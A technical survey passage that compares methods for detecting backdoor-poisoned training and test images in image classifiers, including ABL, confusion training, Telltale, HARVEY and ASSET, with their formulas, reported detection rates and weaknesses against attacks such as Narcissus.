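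Hou and colleagues also tried the detector on training data. They poisoned the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a network on it, scored the training images and retrained without the flagged ones. One of the three attacks was BATT, which uses a 16-degree rotation of the whole image as its trigger.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 92.9% → 89.3% |
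| WaNet | 100% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 94.8% → 87.8% |
| BATT | 100% | 7.9% | 0.9% | 93.9% → 86.0% |

Hou and colleagues summarize the ASR as below 0.5%, though their detailed figures are slightly higher. By either account, the filtering removed the backdoor. It also removed between 3,000 and 4,100 clean images, and the retrained networks were four to eight points less accurate. With WaNet, part of that loss may come from the target class, if the detector discards that class's training images as readily as its test images.

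All three attacks used the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10. *RPP* (2026) examines datasets in which some classes have far more images than others. In one group of its tests on such datasets, IBD-PSC had TPRs of only 30% to 56% and FPRs of 18% to 30%.

### Rotating the picture

A defender can leave the network alone and alter the image. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, do this with training data. They train a network on the suspect data for a few epochs (passes through the data), then compare its internal features for each image before and after a slight rotation and a further geometric distortion. Their score, feature consistency towards transformations (FCT), is the squared distance between the two:

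Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(τ(x))‖²,

where f(x) is the list of feature values for image x and τ is the transformation. Despite the name, a high score means low consistency, and it marks a poisoned image.

In a backdoored network, poisoned images of cats, trucks and frogs sit close together in feature space, because the trigger dominates their features. After the transformation, the cluster breaks up and the images move towards their original classes. Clean images also move, but less. Chen and colleagues think the network overfits the trigger, which varies far less than real objects, and so fails to recognize the trigger when it looks slightly different.

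FCT may help with clean-label attacks, which were a problem for detectors that count changed predictions. Rotating a poisoned picture of a dog probably wouldn't change the model's prediction of "dog", but it could move the picture's features from the cluster around the trigger to the cluster of ordinary dogs, and FCT can measure that movement.

Chen and colleagues use two quotas instead of one threshold. They treat the 5% of images with the highest scores as poisoned and the 20% with the lowest scores as clean, and leave the rest undecided. They report close to 100% precision for both groups in most cases. But their main tests all use a 10% poisoning rate, so the top 5% can include at most half of the poisoned images. At a 1% rate, the same quota would flag 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which at least 2,000 would be clean.

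These quotas are enough for Chen and colleagues, who use the two groups to obtain a model without the backdoor and don't need to find every poisoned image. One method alternates between making the backdoored network unlearn the suspected poisoned images and retraining it on the presumed clean ones. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average ASR over seven attacks from 97.3% to 0.3%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 92.4%. Another method, which trains a new network from scratch, reached an ASR of 1.2% and a clean accuracy of 91.7%.

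To check whether the results were due to FCT, they kept the unlearning method and replaced FCT with three older scores. Two of them failed on BadNets, Blended and a clean-label attack. The third, which uses each image's training loss, worked on most attacks but left an ASR of 25% for Blended. With FCT, the ASR stayed below 0.5% on all four attacks in this comparison. This is good evidence that FCT sorts the images with the highest and lowest scores well, but little evidence about how it sorts the images in between.

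FCT's main weakness is that it depends on the trigger being sensitive to geometric changes. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposes flipping or scaling images before classification, since this can change a trigger's location and appearance, but it also shows how an attacker can make a trigger robust to such changes. The defender can't simply respond with stronger transformations, because *REFINE* (2025) reports that these lower the ASR but inevitably damage the features of clean images.

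### Corrupting the picture in fifteen ways

A single transformation may miss the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes TeCo, which uses 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. TeCo scores inputs to a finished model and needs only the predicted class, so it also works when the defender can query the model but not inspect it.

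For each kind of corruption j, TeCo records the lowest severity at which the predicted class changes, L_j, or 6 if it never changes. The deviation score is the standard deviation of these levels:

TeCo(x) = √[(1/15) · Σⱼ (L_j − L̄)²],

where L̄ is their average. Liu and colleagues found that clean predictions tend to give way at similar severities whatever the corruption. A trigger may survive some corruptions at full strength and fail at once under others.

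With only five kinds of corruption, a clean image might give levels of 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, and a poisoned one 1, 6, 6, 1 and 6. The average levels are 3.4 and 4, so the two images are about equally robust overall, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.4. This test would miss a trigger that survives every corruption, because the level would be 6 each time and the standard deviation would be 0. It would also miss a trigger that fails under every corruption at the lowest severity, since those levels would be identical too.

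The average AUC across seven attacks, five datasets and four architectures was 0.943. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 1 for defenders who have no clean images to calibrate on, and it classified about 79% of inputs correctly. Nearly half of their test inputs carried the trigger. In a stream of 1,000 inputs with only 10 poisoned, the same threshold would produce about 8 correct flags and 208 false ones, assuming it misclassified clean and poisoned inputs equally often.

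Hou and colleagues got less consistent results. They measured an AUC of 0.675 for TeCo against Blended on CIFAR-10, compared with the 0.935 that Liu and colleagues had reported with a related network. TeCo is also slow because an image can need 75 extra predictions. An attacker who controls the training can even out the responses. With SSBA on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.59, while the ASR fell only from 97% to 92%.

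### Why poisoned predictions sometimes change and sometimes hold

To see how one backdoor can produce both signs, suppose a network gives points to each class and predicts the one with the most. The ordinary content of a cat picture gives "cat" 5 points, and the trigger gives the target class, "plane", 12 points. Training on the trigger has also left a bias of 2 points towards "plane" on every input.

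| Disturbance | Clean cat (cat / plane) | Cat with trigger (cat / plane) | Whose prediction changes? | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 2 | 5 / 14 | – | – |
| Random neurons off, leaving 30% of the content and trigger signals | 1.5 / 2 | 1.5 / 5.6 | Clean | PSBD |
| Late layers amplified, raising the bias to 8 | 5 / 8 | 5 / 20 | Clean | IBD-PSC |
| The trigger's own neurons off | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | Poisoned | DDP |
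| Picture rotated, so that the trigger no longer registers | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 | Poisoned | FCT |

Random dropout weakens every signal, and the trigger lasts longest because it is the strongest. DDP bases its pruning on the suspect image's own activations, so when the image is poisoned, the pruning targets the trigger. Rotation also disrupts the trigger more than the cat, because the network has learned to recognize cats in many positions but the trigger in only one form. Some of TeCo's corruptions destroy the trigger and others mainly blur the cat, so TeCo measures how uneven their effects are instead of counting changes.

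Detectors also differ in which images' predictions they count. DDP counts changes over the whole batch because an image's own prediction is a poor guide under this kind of pruning. A clean cat picture, for example, would direct the pruning at the neurons that recognize cats, so its own prediction might change as well. PSBD, IBD-PSC, FCT and TeCo use only the image they are scoring, so they can score an input that arrives alone, though PSBD and FCT first need a network trained on the suspect dataset.

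Poisoned images can be either more or less sensitive than clean ones to changes in the image, even with the same attack. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) tested perturbations computed to mislead the network, and most poisoned images from BadNets and Blended kept their predictions. Under Chen and colleagues' rotation, the features of poisoned images from the same two attacks move further than those of clean ones. A defender who disturbs the image therefore has to make an assumption about the kind of trigger. BATT would be a bad case for FCT because its trigger is itself a rotation. Rotating a clean image might add the trigger, and the clean image's features could then move further than those of a poisoned one.

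## Can poisoned samples be separated while the model is training?

PSBD and FCT train a network on the suspect data and then disturb the network or the images. Training also provides evidence, because a network learns some samples faster than others. Some detectors only record how the network's error on each sample changes during training. Others alter the training to widen the difference between the errors on poisoned and clean samples. The methods below all inspect training data, not inputs to a finished model.

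### Samples that the network learns too fast

The loss measures a network's error on a sample. Classifiers normally use the cross-entropy loss,

ℓ(x, y) = −log p_y(x),

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the supplied label y of image x. If that probability is 10%, the loss is 2.3. If it is 99%, the loss is 0.01.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean samples. In every case, the loss fell faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean samples during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. Most triggers vary less than real objects, so they are easier to learn. The loss on poisoned samples fell faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate and for higher poisoning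 rates.

Li and colleagues found that stopping after five epochs and discarding the samples with the lowest loss is ineffective. Although the average loss of poisoned samples is low by then, some still have a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples also have a low loss.

Their method, ABL, stops the loss on clean samples from falling so far. Early in training it replaces the ordinary loss with

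ℓ_LGA = sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where γ is a threshold, normally 0.5. Above the threshold the sign is +1, and each training step lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign is −1, and the step raises the loss again. The loss on a clean sample should then hover around 0.5, where the network gives the supplied label a probability of about 61%. Li and colleagues argue that poisoned samples escape this trap because their loss falls so quickly.

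After 20 of 100 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. In the remaining epochs it raises the loss on the isolated samples while lowering it on the rest, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. Without the threshold, many of the isolated samples were clean.

ABL is more a way to train a clean model than a full detector. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the 1% of samples it isolates can include at most a tenth of the poisoned ones, but that is often enough for unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over ten attacks fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy was about one point higher than without the defence. With half of the dataset poisoned, ABL still cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 5%, but the ASR of Blended was 27% even with the defence.

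Discarding the isolated samples was less effective than unlearning them. In a BadNets test, Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the data and retrained a network on the rest. The ASR was still 11%, compared with 3% for ABL's usual procedure.

### Triggers that take longer to learn

Most of these results come from easily learned triggers at a high poisoning rate. Even in the original tests, the loss fell more slowly for SIG and for two attacks that manipulate the network's internal features.

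*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that break the assumption more clearly. One is a source-specific backdoor, like TaCT, with airplanes as the source class. Because of the cover samples, the network has to learn the combination of trigger and airplane, which is harder than learning the trigger alone. The loss was often higher on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones.

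The other is Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint noise pattern, optimized to affect the network as strongly as the real features of the target class. Narcissus needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.05%. In Gao and colleagues' test, the loss on these images stayed above the average clean loss throughout 400 epochs, so a detector that flags low losses would discard clean images first.

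Pan and colleagues used ABL as a detector and measured a true positive rate of 93% against Blended, 28% against WaNet and 0% against Narcissus.

### Comparing whole loss curves

Gao and colleagues still use the loss, but they don't assume that it is lower for poisoned samples. Their detector, Telltale, compares the shapes of the loss curves and needs no clean reference set:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way and record the loss on every sample in each epoch.
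2. Keep only the epochs after the network has converged, meaning that its loss on a validation set has levelled off. In one run of 120 epochs, these were epochs 93 to 120.
3. Compress each curve with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a shorter code. This reduces noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which expresses a sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
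5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups. A clean dataset should form a single group.

For a sequence of T values L₀, L₁, …, the Fourier transform gives

X_k = Σ_t L_t · e^(−2πikt/T).

The size of X_k measures the strength of the wave with k cycles, and its phase shows where in its cycle the wave starts. The transform separates rapid fluctuations from slow ones. For example, the loss curves (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3) have the same average and spread, but the size of X₁ is 0 for the first and 0.28 for the second, while the size of X₂ is 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second.

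Telltale transforms the compressed code, not the loss curve itself, so these frequencies don't have such a simple meaning. Gao and colleagues attribute the separation to the network learning two tasks, ordinary recognition and the backdoor. They don't predict which frequencies should differ, and the support for the method is experimental.

On CIFAR-10, Telltale's TPR was between 97% and 100% for BadNets, Blended, WaNet and ISSBA (another name for SSBA), and its FPR was at most 0.23%. Its TPR was 97% for the source-specific backdoor and about 96% for Narcissus. The Narcissus attack used only 25 poisoned images, so Telltale's FPR of 0.61% meant discarding about 300 clean images to remove 24 poisoned ones.

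Telltale depends heavily on its Fourier transform and compression steps. In a test with 1% poisoned samples, leaving out the Fourier transform lowered the TPR to 83% and raised the FPR to 40%. Leaving out the compression gave a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 35%. With both steps, the TPR for BadNets was 99.9% and the FPR was 0.17%.

Gao and colleagues didn't retrain networks on the filtered data, so the remaining ASR is unknown. They examined the 81 poisoned images that Telltale missed in the WaNet and ISSBA tests. The backdoored network assigned 32 of them to the target class but not the other 49, which suggests that many of the missed images contributed little to the backdoor.

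Because Telltale needs only a loss, it also works on tasks without classes. In a test on estimating people's ages from photographs, it found all the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 0.04%.

### Making ordinary images impossible to learn

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders shouldn't rely on differences between poisoned and clean samples that happen to appear in ordinary training. Once the attacker has handed over the data, the defender controls training and can train a network purely to expose poisoned samples, which doesn't require the network to be accurate.

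They express the argument as a comparison between two maximum TPRs at the same permitted FPR, ε:

Q̃ = max_ξ TPR(θ̃, ξ) and Q* = max_{ξ, A} TPR(A(D), ξ).

Here θ̃ is the ordinarily trained network, ξ is the rule for flagging samples, D is the suspect dataset, and A is a training procedure the defender can choose. Q* can't be lower than Q̃, because ordinary training is one of the choices for A. This is true almost by definition and doesn't help the defender find the best procedure. The defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so they can't calculate the TPR and may choose a procedure that performs worse than ordinary training.

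Qi and colleagues' own choice is confusion training. They first train a network normally on the suspect data. Each further training step combines a mini-batch of suspect images with a mini-batch of clean reference images that have deliberately wrong labels. The loss is

ℓ_CT = [ℓ(suspect) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(confusion)] / λ,

where λ is chosen so that the wrongly labelled images count for more. Afterwards, they flag a suspect image if the network's prediction matches its supplied label.

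A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 20, and cats are equally common in both mini-batches. The suspect images supply 5% of the total weight on cat pictures, all of it for the label "cat". The reference images supply the other 95%, spread over nine wrong labels, or about 10.6% each. A network that can't tell the two sources apart minimizes its loss by matching these shares, so "cat" becomes its least likely prediction, and its predictions for clean cat pictures no longer match their labels. In a simple attack without cover samples, the trigger appears only in the suspect data and always with the target label, so the network can still predict that label when the trigger is present.

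In this simplified case, λ has to exceed 10. At exactly 10, "cat" and each wrong label would all have a share of 10%.

The wrong labels must change at every step. If they stayed the same, a large network could memorize both the reference images and the suspect images, and every suspect image would match its label. Qi and colleagues also repeat the procedure in rounds. After each round they drop some of the suspect samples with the highest loss, which are mostly clean, so the next round starts with a higher poisoning rate. Finally, they flag samples only in classes that seem to contain two distinct groups.

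With 2,000 clean reference images, confusion training caught at least 96% of the poisoned samples in each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. For nine attacks on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, it caught at least 94% and wrongly flagged at most 2.6%. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack success rate was below 5% in every test. Confusion training also worked well against most of the clean-label attacks that defeat other detectors, and it caught 100% of the samples poisoned by SIG. Qi and colleagues' results were much less stable when they used VGG and DenseNet networks instead of a ResNet.

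A smaller reference set mainly causes more clean samples to be wrongly flagged as poisoned. With 250 images, the FPR rose as high as 21%, and the lowest TPR was 84%. The retrained networks still had a clean accuracy above 91%.

Confusion training has a more basic weakness against Narcissus, where Pan and colleagues measured a TPR of 0% and Gao and colleagues measured 12%. Pan and colleagues explain that the trigger is closely entangled with the normal features of the target class. Disrupting the link between those features and their label therefore disrupts the trigger's effect too.

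### Training a network to know only the backdoor

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) presents HARVEY, which also trains a network that is useless for ordinary classification. HARVEY needs no clean reference set. It starts with a rough split of the suspect data and refines that split in rounds, training a reference network on the suspected poisoned samples and making it unlearn the presumed clean ones.

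To divide the data, Zhao and Wressnegger use the reverse cross-entropy loss. For an ordinary label it simplifies to

ℓ_RCE = C · (1 − p_y(x)),

where C is a positive constant. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it can't exceed a fixed maximum, which makes it easier to set a threshold. They use C/2, so a sample counts as poisoned if the reference network gives its label a probability above one half. The method has four stages:

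1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. Treat the half with the lowest loss as suspected poisoned samples and the rest as clean.
2. Train a new reference network on the suspected half for ten epochs, then make it unlearn the presumed clean samples for one epoch. Divide the whole dataset again with the C/2 threshold. Start the next round with the lowest-loss half of the newly suspected samples.
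3. Recover clean samples of the target class. By the last round, the reference network favours the target class so strongly that many of these samples look poisoned. The reference network from the first round still recognizes some ordinary features, so it can separate them.
4. Train the final model on everything that the method now considers clean.

The division improves because each round trains on a more heavily poisoned set. In one test with Blended, it stabilized after about ten rounds.

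Against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, HARVEY found an average of 99.7% of the poisoned samples, but about a third of the samples it discarded were clean. At these rates, it would discard about 2,600 clean images from a dataset with 5,000 poisoned images, an FPR of nearly 6%. The final models had an average ASR of 0.9% and lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy. In the same tests, ABL left an average ASR of 11.2% and lost about five points of accuracy.

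Learning the backdoor requires less network capacity than learning all the ordinary classes. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested D-ST, Chen and colleagues' FCT-based method, which tries to identify clean samples. Against BadNets, D-ST isolated nearly all the poisoned images with a ResNet-18 but only 7% with a much smaller network, while HARVEY isolated all of them with both networks.

The first division still assumes that most poisoned samples have a low loss. Five of the six attacks in the main CIFAR-10 tests changed labels and poisoned 10% of the dataset. The sixth, a clean-label attack, poisoned half of the target class, or 5% of the dataset. These results are weak evidence of how the method would handle Narcissus, whose few poisoned images could start in the wrong half. *Mellivora Capensis* takes a similar approach, making a backdoored network unlearn the samples identified as clean and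 then retraining it on the remaining data.

### How ASSET separates the losses

Pan and colleagues designed ASSET for cases in which poisoned samples don't naturally have an unusual loss. It uses 1,000 clean reference images without labels and assumes that at most half of the training data is poisoned. In its simplest form, ASSET repeats two steps:

1. Take a mini-batch of clean reference images and adjust the network to lower a chosen loss. This is gradient descent.
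2. Take a mini-batch of suspect images and adjust the network to raise the same loss. This is gradient ascent.

The clean images in the suspect mini-batch resemble the reference images, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images appear only in the second step, and their loss rises. Written as one objective, the network's weights θ should minimize

(1/|D_b|) · Σ L(f(x_b | θ)) − (1/|D_s|) · Σ L(f(x_s | θ)),

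where D_b is the clean reference set, D_s is the suspect dataset, and the sums run over their images. Pan and colleagues alternate the steps because optimizing both parts together was unstable.

Their loss doesn't require labels. Before a classifier calculates probabilities, it gives each class a number called a logit. For k classes with logits z₁ to z_k and average z̄, the loss is their variance:

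L_var = (1/k) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)².

With four classes, the output (0, 0, 0, 0) has an average of 0 and a loss of 0, and it gives each class a probability of 25%. The output (4, 0, 0, 0) has an average of 1 and a loss of (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, and it gives the first class a probability of about 95%. ASSET therefore pushes the network towards flat outputs on clean images and uneven outputs on poisoned images.

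If the suspect data has labels, Pan and colleagues use cross-entropy in the ascent step because it separates the samples sooner. They keep L_var for the descent step even when the reference images have labels, because a small mini-batch may lack some classes and L_var is less sensitive to this, since it treats all classes alike. With ten classes, a flat output has a cross-entropy of log 10, or about 2.3, so the clean samples' losses should stay near that value while the poisoned samples' losses rise above it.

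Pan and colleagues support the idea with a result from statistics, Le Cam's bound. The lowest possible error in telling apart samples from two distributions P₁ and P₂ is

½ · (1 − ‖P₁ − P₂‖_TV),

where the total variation distance ‖P₁ − P₂‖_TV is 1 if the distributions never overlap. If altered images never occur naturally, the bound is zero and a perfect detector exists. The argument doesn't show that two alternating training steps will find it, and Pan and colleagues leave the theory of their procedure as an open problem.

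### Why one loop is not enough

At a poisoning rate of 1%, a mini-batch of 128 contains one or two poisoned images on average. The ascent step follows the average gradient over the whole mini-batch, so clean images determine nearly all of it. The step may therefore hardly raise the loss on the poisoned images.

If an attack takes many epochs to work, the detector has to train for longer, and a large network can then memorize individual images. If it does, the two steps may no longer cancel, so that the network gives a low loss to the 1,000 reference images and a high loss to the entire suspect dataset, including its clean part.

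Both problems would disappear if the ascent step used only poisoned images. ASSET approximates this with an inner loop that selects the most suspicious images from each suspect mini-batch. A second network is trained normally on the suspect data, and its outputs serve as features for a small network M, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. M learns to return 0 for images from the clean mini-batch and 1 for images from the suspect one.

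This again works because the suspect mini-batch contains clean images. Images like these appear with both answers, so M can't fit both and should return about 0.5 for them. Poisoned images appear only with the answer 1, so M can learn to return nearly 1 for them. M is small so that it can't easily memorize the images.

Suppose a mini-batch of 128 images contains six poisoned ones, and the inner loop selects eight images, five of them poisoned. Poisoned images then make up about 63% of the images used in the ascent step, compared with about 5% of the mini-batch. The selection can miss some poisoned images because the outer loop later scores the whole dataset.

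Pan and colleagues tested both versions against BadNets. At a 5% poisoning rate, the outer loop alone had a TPR of 39% and an FPR of 37%, so it did little better than random flagging. Adding the inner loop raised the TPR to 99.5% and lowered the FPR to 5.2%. In their main results, they report an FPR of 0.55% for the same attack and rate, and they don't explain the difference. At a 20% rate, the outer loop alone reached a TPR of 97%, and the inner loop raised it by about three percentage points.

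### Two thresholds for two purposes

The inner loop needs a selection with few clean images, even if it misses poisoned ones. Pan and colleagues select images whose adjusted outlyingness is at least 2, rather than a fixed quota. Adjusted outlyingness measures how far a score lies from the median relative to the spread of the scores, with an allowance for lopsided distributions, so the score cutoff adapts to each mini-batch.

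After the last outer step, ASSET scores every suspect image to find as many poisoned ones as possible. It sets aside the half with the highest losses, which removes all the poisoned images if the clean and poisoned groups have separated. It then fits one bell curve to the remaining losses and flags every image in the dataset whose loss has a density below 10⁻⁶ under that curve. For a curve with a standard deviation of 1, this threshold is about five standard deviations above the centre. ASSET doesn't use the common approach of fitting two bell curves, one for each group, because this tends to split the large clean group in two when only a few samples are poisoned.

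This rule would normally flag some clean images too. If the losses in a clean dataset followed a bell curve, their lower half would have a lower centre and a narrower spread than the whole. The cutoff from the fitted curve would then flag roughly 1% of clean images. Pan and colleagues expect to flag fewer because their training should keep the clean losses tightly bunched.

### ASSET against seven other detectors

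Pan and colleagues compared ASSET with seven detectors on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Two were ABL and confusion training. Another four, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, Activation Clustering and Beatrix, look for unusual patterns inside a trained network. The last, STRIP, mixes images and examines the network's outputs. They tested seven attacks, which poisoned between 0.05% and 10% of the dataset.

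| Detector | Average TPR | Lowest TPR | Average FPR | Average ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 51.9% | 0% | 3.6% | 52.1% |
| SPECTRE | 68.2% | 0% | 3.1% | 50.9% |
| Beatrix | 70.4% | 12.0% | 1.5% | 39.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 48.9% | 0% | 32.0% | 67.1% |
| ABL | 60.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 59.6% |
| STRIP | 40.0% | 0% | 6.4% | 57.8% |
| Confusion training | 83.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 19.9% |
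| ASSET | 95.8% | 90.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

ASSET has a higher average TPR than confusion training only because of its result on Narcissus. On the other six attacks, confusion training averaged 97.5% and ASSET 96.4%, though ASSET flagged about a third as many clean images. Against Narcissus, ASSET found 23 of the 25 poisoned images, and the ASR after retraining was 9.7%.

ASSET had its lowest TPR and highest FPR on WaNet, where it missed about 465 of 5,000 poisoned images and discarded about 3,600 clean ones. Even so, the ASR after retraining was only 1.9%.

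The poisoning rate made a greater difference to the other detectors. This table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering:

| Attack | Poisoned images before filtering | ABL | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| BadNets | 500 | 32 | 0 | 17 |
| BadNets | 2,500 | 365 | 20 | 13 |
| BadNets | 10,000 | 4,590 | 16 | 7 |
| BadNets | 25,000 | 1,944 | 25,000 | 4 |
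| Blended | 25 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Blended | 500 | 41 | 16 | 2 |
| Blended | 2,500 | 1,023 | 33 | 0 |
| Blended | 10,000 | 4,965 | 3,659 | 13 |
| Blended | 25,000 | 13,959 | 25,000 | 8 |

Pan and colleagues count a defense as failing if it leaves more than 30 poisoned images in the dataset, because that many still allowed an attack success rate above 30%. ASSET always left fewer than 30. Confusion training missed every poisoned image when half of the dataset was poisoned. Pan and colleagues suggest that its settings suit only low poisoning rates.

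### A less favourable test of ASSET

Gao and colleagues later tested ASSET and confusion training alongside Telltale on CIFAR-10. They included a clean dataset, for which only the FPR matters:

| Dataset | ASSET TPR / FPR | Confusion training TPR / FPR | Telltale TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – / 37.0% | – / 6.6% | – / 1.2% |
| Source-specific backdoor, 2% poisoned | 73.4% / 37.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 97.6% / 0.5% |
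| Narcissus, 0.05% poisoned | 90.7% / 1.5% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 95.5% / 0.6% |
| Adap-Blend, 0.3% poisoned | 65.3% / 24.6% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 95.3% / 2.0% |

An FPR of 37% on a clean dataset would make ASSET impractical for routine screening, since most datasets aren't poisoned. The inner loop may cause these false positives. When a mini-batch has no poisoned images, the loop can still select the most unusual clean ones, and the ascent step then makes them stand out more.

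But that explanation doesn't fit the Narcissus result. With 25 poisoned images in the dataset, about 94% of mini-batches of 128 would contain none, yet the FPR was only 1.5%. So few images seem unlikely to make such a difference. Gao and colleagues were also testing competitors to their own detector, and their FPR for confusion training on clean CIFAR-10 data is three times the 2.2% that Qi and colleagues measured. An independent test on clean datasets would help settle the matter.

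The source-specific backdoor is a harder case for ASSET because the cover samples also carry the trigger. Like the poisoned samples, they differ from the clean reference images, so ASSET may flag them too. But they made up only 4% of that dataset, so even if ASSET flagged all of them and the test counted them as clean, they would account for about four points of the 37.5% FPR.

### What the defender must supply

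| Method | Clean reference images in the CIFAR-10 tests | Needs labels on the suspect data? | Training time compared with one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | None | Yes | About half |
| Telltale | None | Yes, or another training target | At least one full run |
| Confusion training | 2,000 | Yes | 3.5 times |
| HARVEY | None | Yes | 1.8 times, including the final model |
| ASSET | 1,000 | No | Twice |

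Pan and colleagues timed ABL, confusion training and ASSET on the same graphics card, where an ordinary run took 1,800 seconds. Their time for ABL covers its use as a detector. Zhao and Wressnegger timed HARVEY separately. ASSET's variance loss also lets it inspect the unlabelled data used in self-supervised learning.

Pan and colleagues describe the clean images for confusion training as labelled. Qi and colleagues say labels are unnecessary because the network from the first training run can predict them accurately enough. Yang and colleagues assume labelled clean images for their 2026 detector.

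ASSET depends more on how closely its clean images resemble the training data than on how many there are. With only ten clean images, it detected 98% of BadNets samples in CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, it detected 99%, because the two datasets contain similar kinds of photographs. With traffic signs from GTSRB, it flagged every clean training image and no poisoned ones.

Poisoned images in the reference set are a more serious danger. One poisoned image among 1,000 lowered the TPR from 99.5% to 85%, and ten lowered it to 0.2%. With these images in the reference set, the descent step also reduces the loss on the trigger, which cancels the increase that ASSET relies on. Pan and colleagues consider it difficult for an attacker to slip images into that set because defenders inspect it carefully.

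ABL, as originally designed, isolates samples while training the final model, so the defender needs no second run. The other methods make their final selection only after training at least one network that the defender then discards. However, these methods produce a filtered dataset, and Qi and colleagues point out that the defender can clean the data with a small network and then train a larger network of a different design on the result.

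## How accurate are detectors when tested on the same attacks?

Published figures for a single detector can differ widely, as they do for ASSET, because each team chooses its own attacks, poisoning rates and settings. Yang and colleagues removed some of these differences by testing their own detector, SCR, alongside eight others on the same poisoned training sets. They used a ResNet-18 and averaged ten runs for each result.

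The tests cover twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly with 1% or 5% of the dataset poisoned. Seven recur in the literature, from BadNets to Adap-Blend. Two more change labels as well as images. BPP slightly reduces an image's range of colours, and FTrojan alters its frequencies. The remaining three are clean-label attacks. LC weakens an image's ordinary features so that the network relies on the trigger, COMBAT trains a second network to generate triggers, and BAAT uses a meaningful attribute of the image as the trigger.

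Yang and colleagues kept only attacks with an attack success rate above 80%. This left nine attacks each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. BAAT was the only clean-label attack among them.

### Detectors that read features and gradients

Before a network assigns a class to an image, it turns the image into a list of feature values. Seven of the nine detectors use these values or their gradients to look for poisoned images. The other two are PSBD, which uses dropout, and confusion training.

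The approach goes back to Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For each class, they find the direction v in which the features vary most and give image i the score

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²,

where hᵢ is the image's feature vector and h̄ is the class average. They then remove the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker may have poisoned. When they added 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, at most seven remained. They also prove that the method works if

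‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the μs are the average features of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. At a share of 10%, the averages must be 7.7σ apart, and at 1% they must be 24.5σ apart. The method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why rare poisoned samples are harder to find.

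*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) handles cases where clean images vary so much that v misses the trigger. It estimates the spread of the clean features with robust statistics, which a small share of bad data cannot distort much, and rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In one test with 250 poisoned images, its score found none without rescaling, 119 with ordinary rescaling and 245 with robust rescaling.

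In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) split an image's features into the identity of its class and a variation such as pose or lighting. Their detector, SCAn, assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class, and tests whether two groups describe a class better than one. They designed SCAn to catch TaCT, an attack they introduced in the same paper.

Beatrix, from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together, and compares them with those of clean images from the same class. SAM-Beatrix adds sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that here strengthens the activations linked to the backdoor. FLARE, which needs no clean images, combines features from several layers and searches for the combination that best separates two groups.

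*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces AGPD, which calculates a gradient for each image showing how the network's output for the supplied label would change if each feature changed. In the target class, these gradients point in widely different directions because the network assigns the same label to two very different kinds of image. AGPD selects classes with an unusually wide spread and flags images whose gradients point away from that of a known clean image.

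### How SCR finds a shared shift

All these methods have to cope with the variety of clean images. SCR tries to subtract that variety from each image before it looks for poison:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features of every suspect image and every clean reference image.
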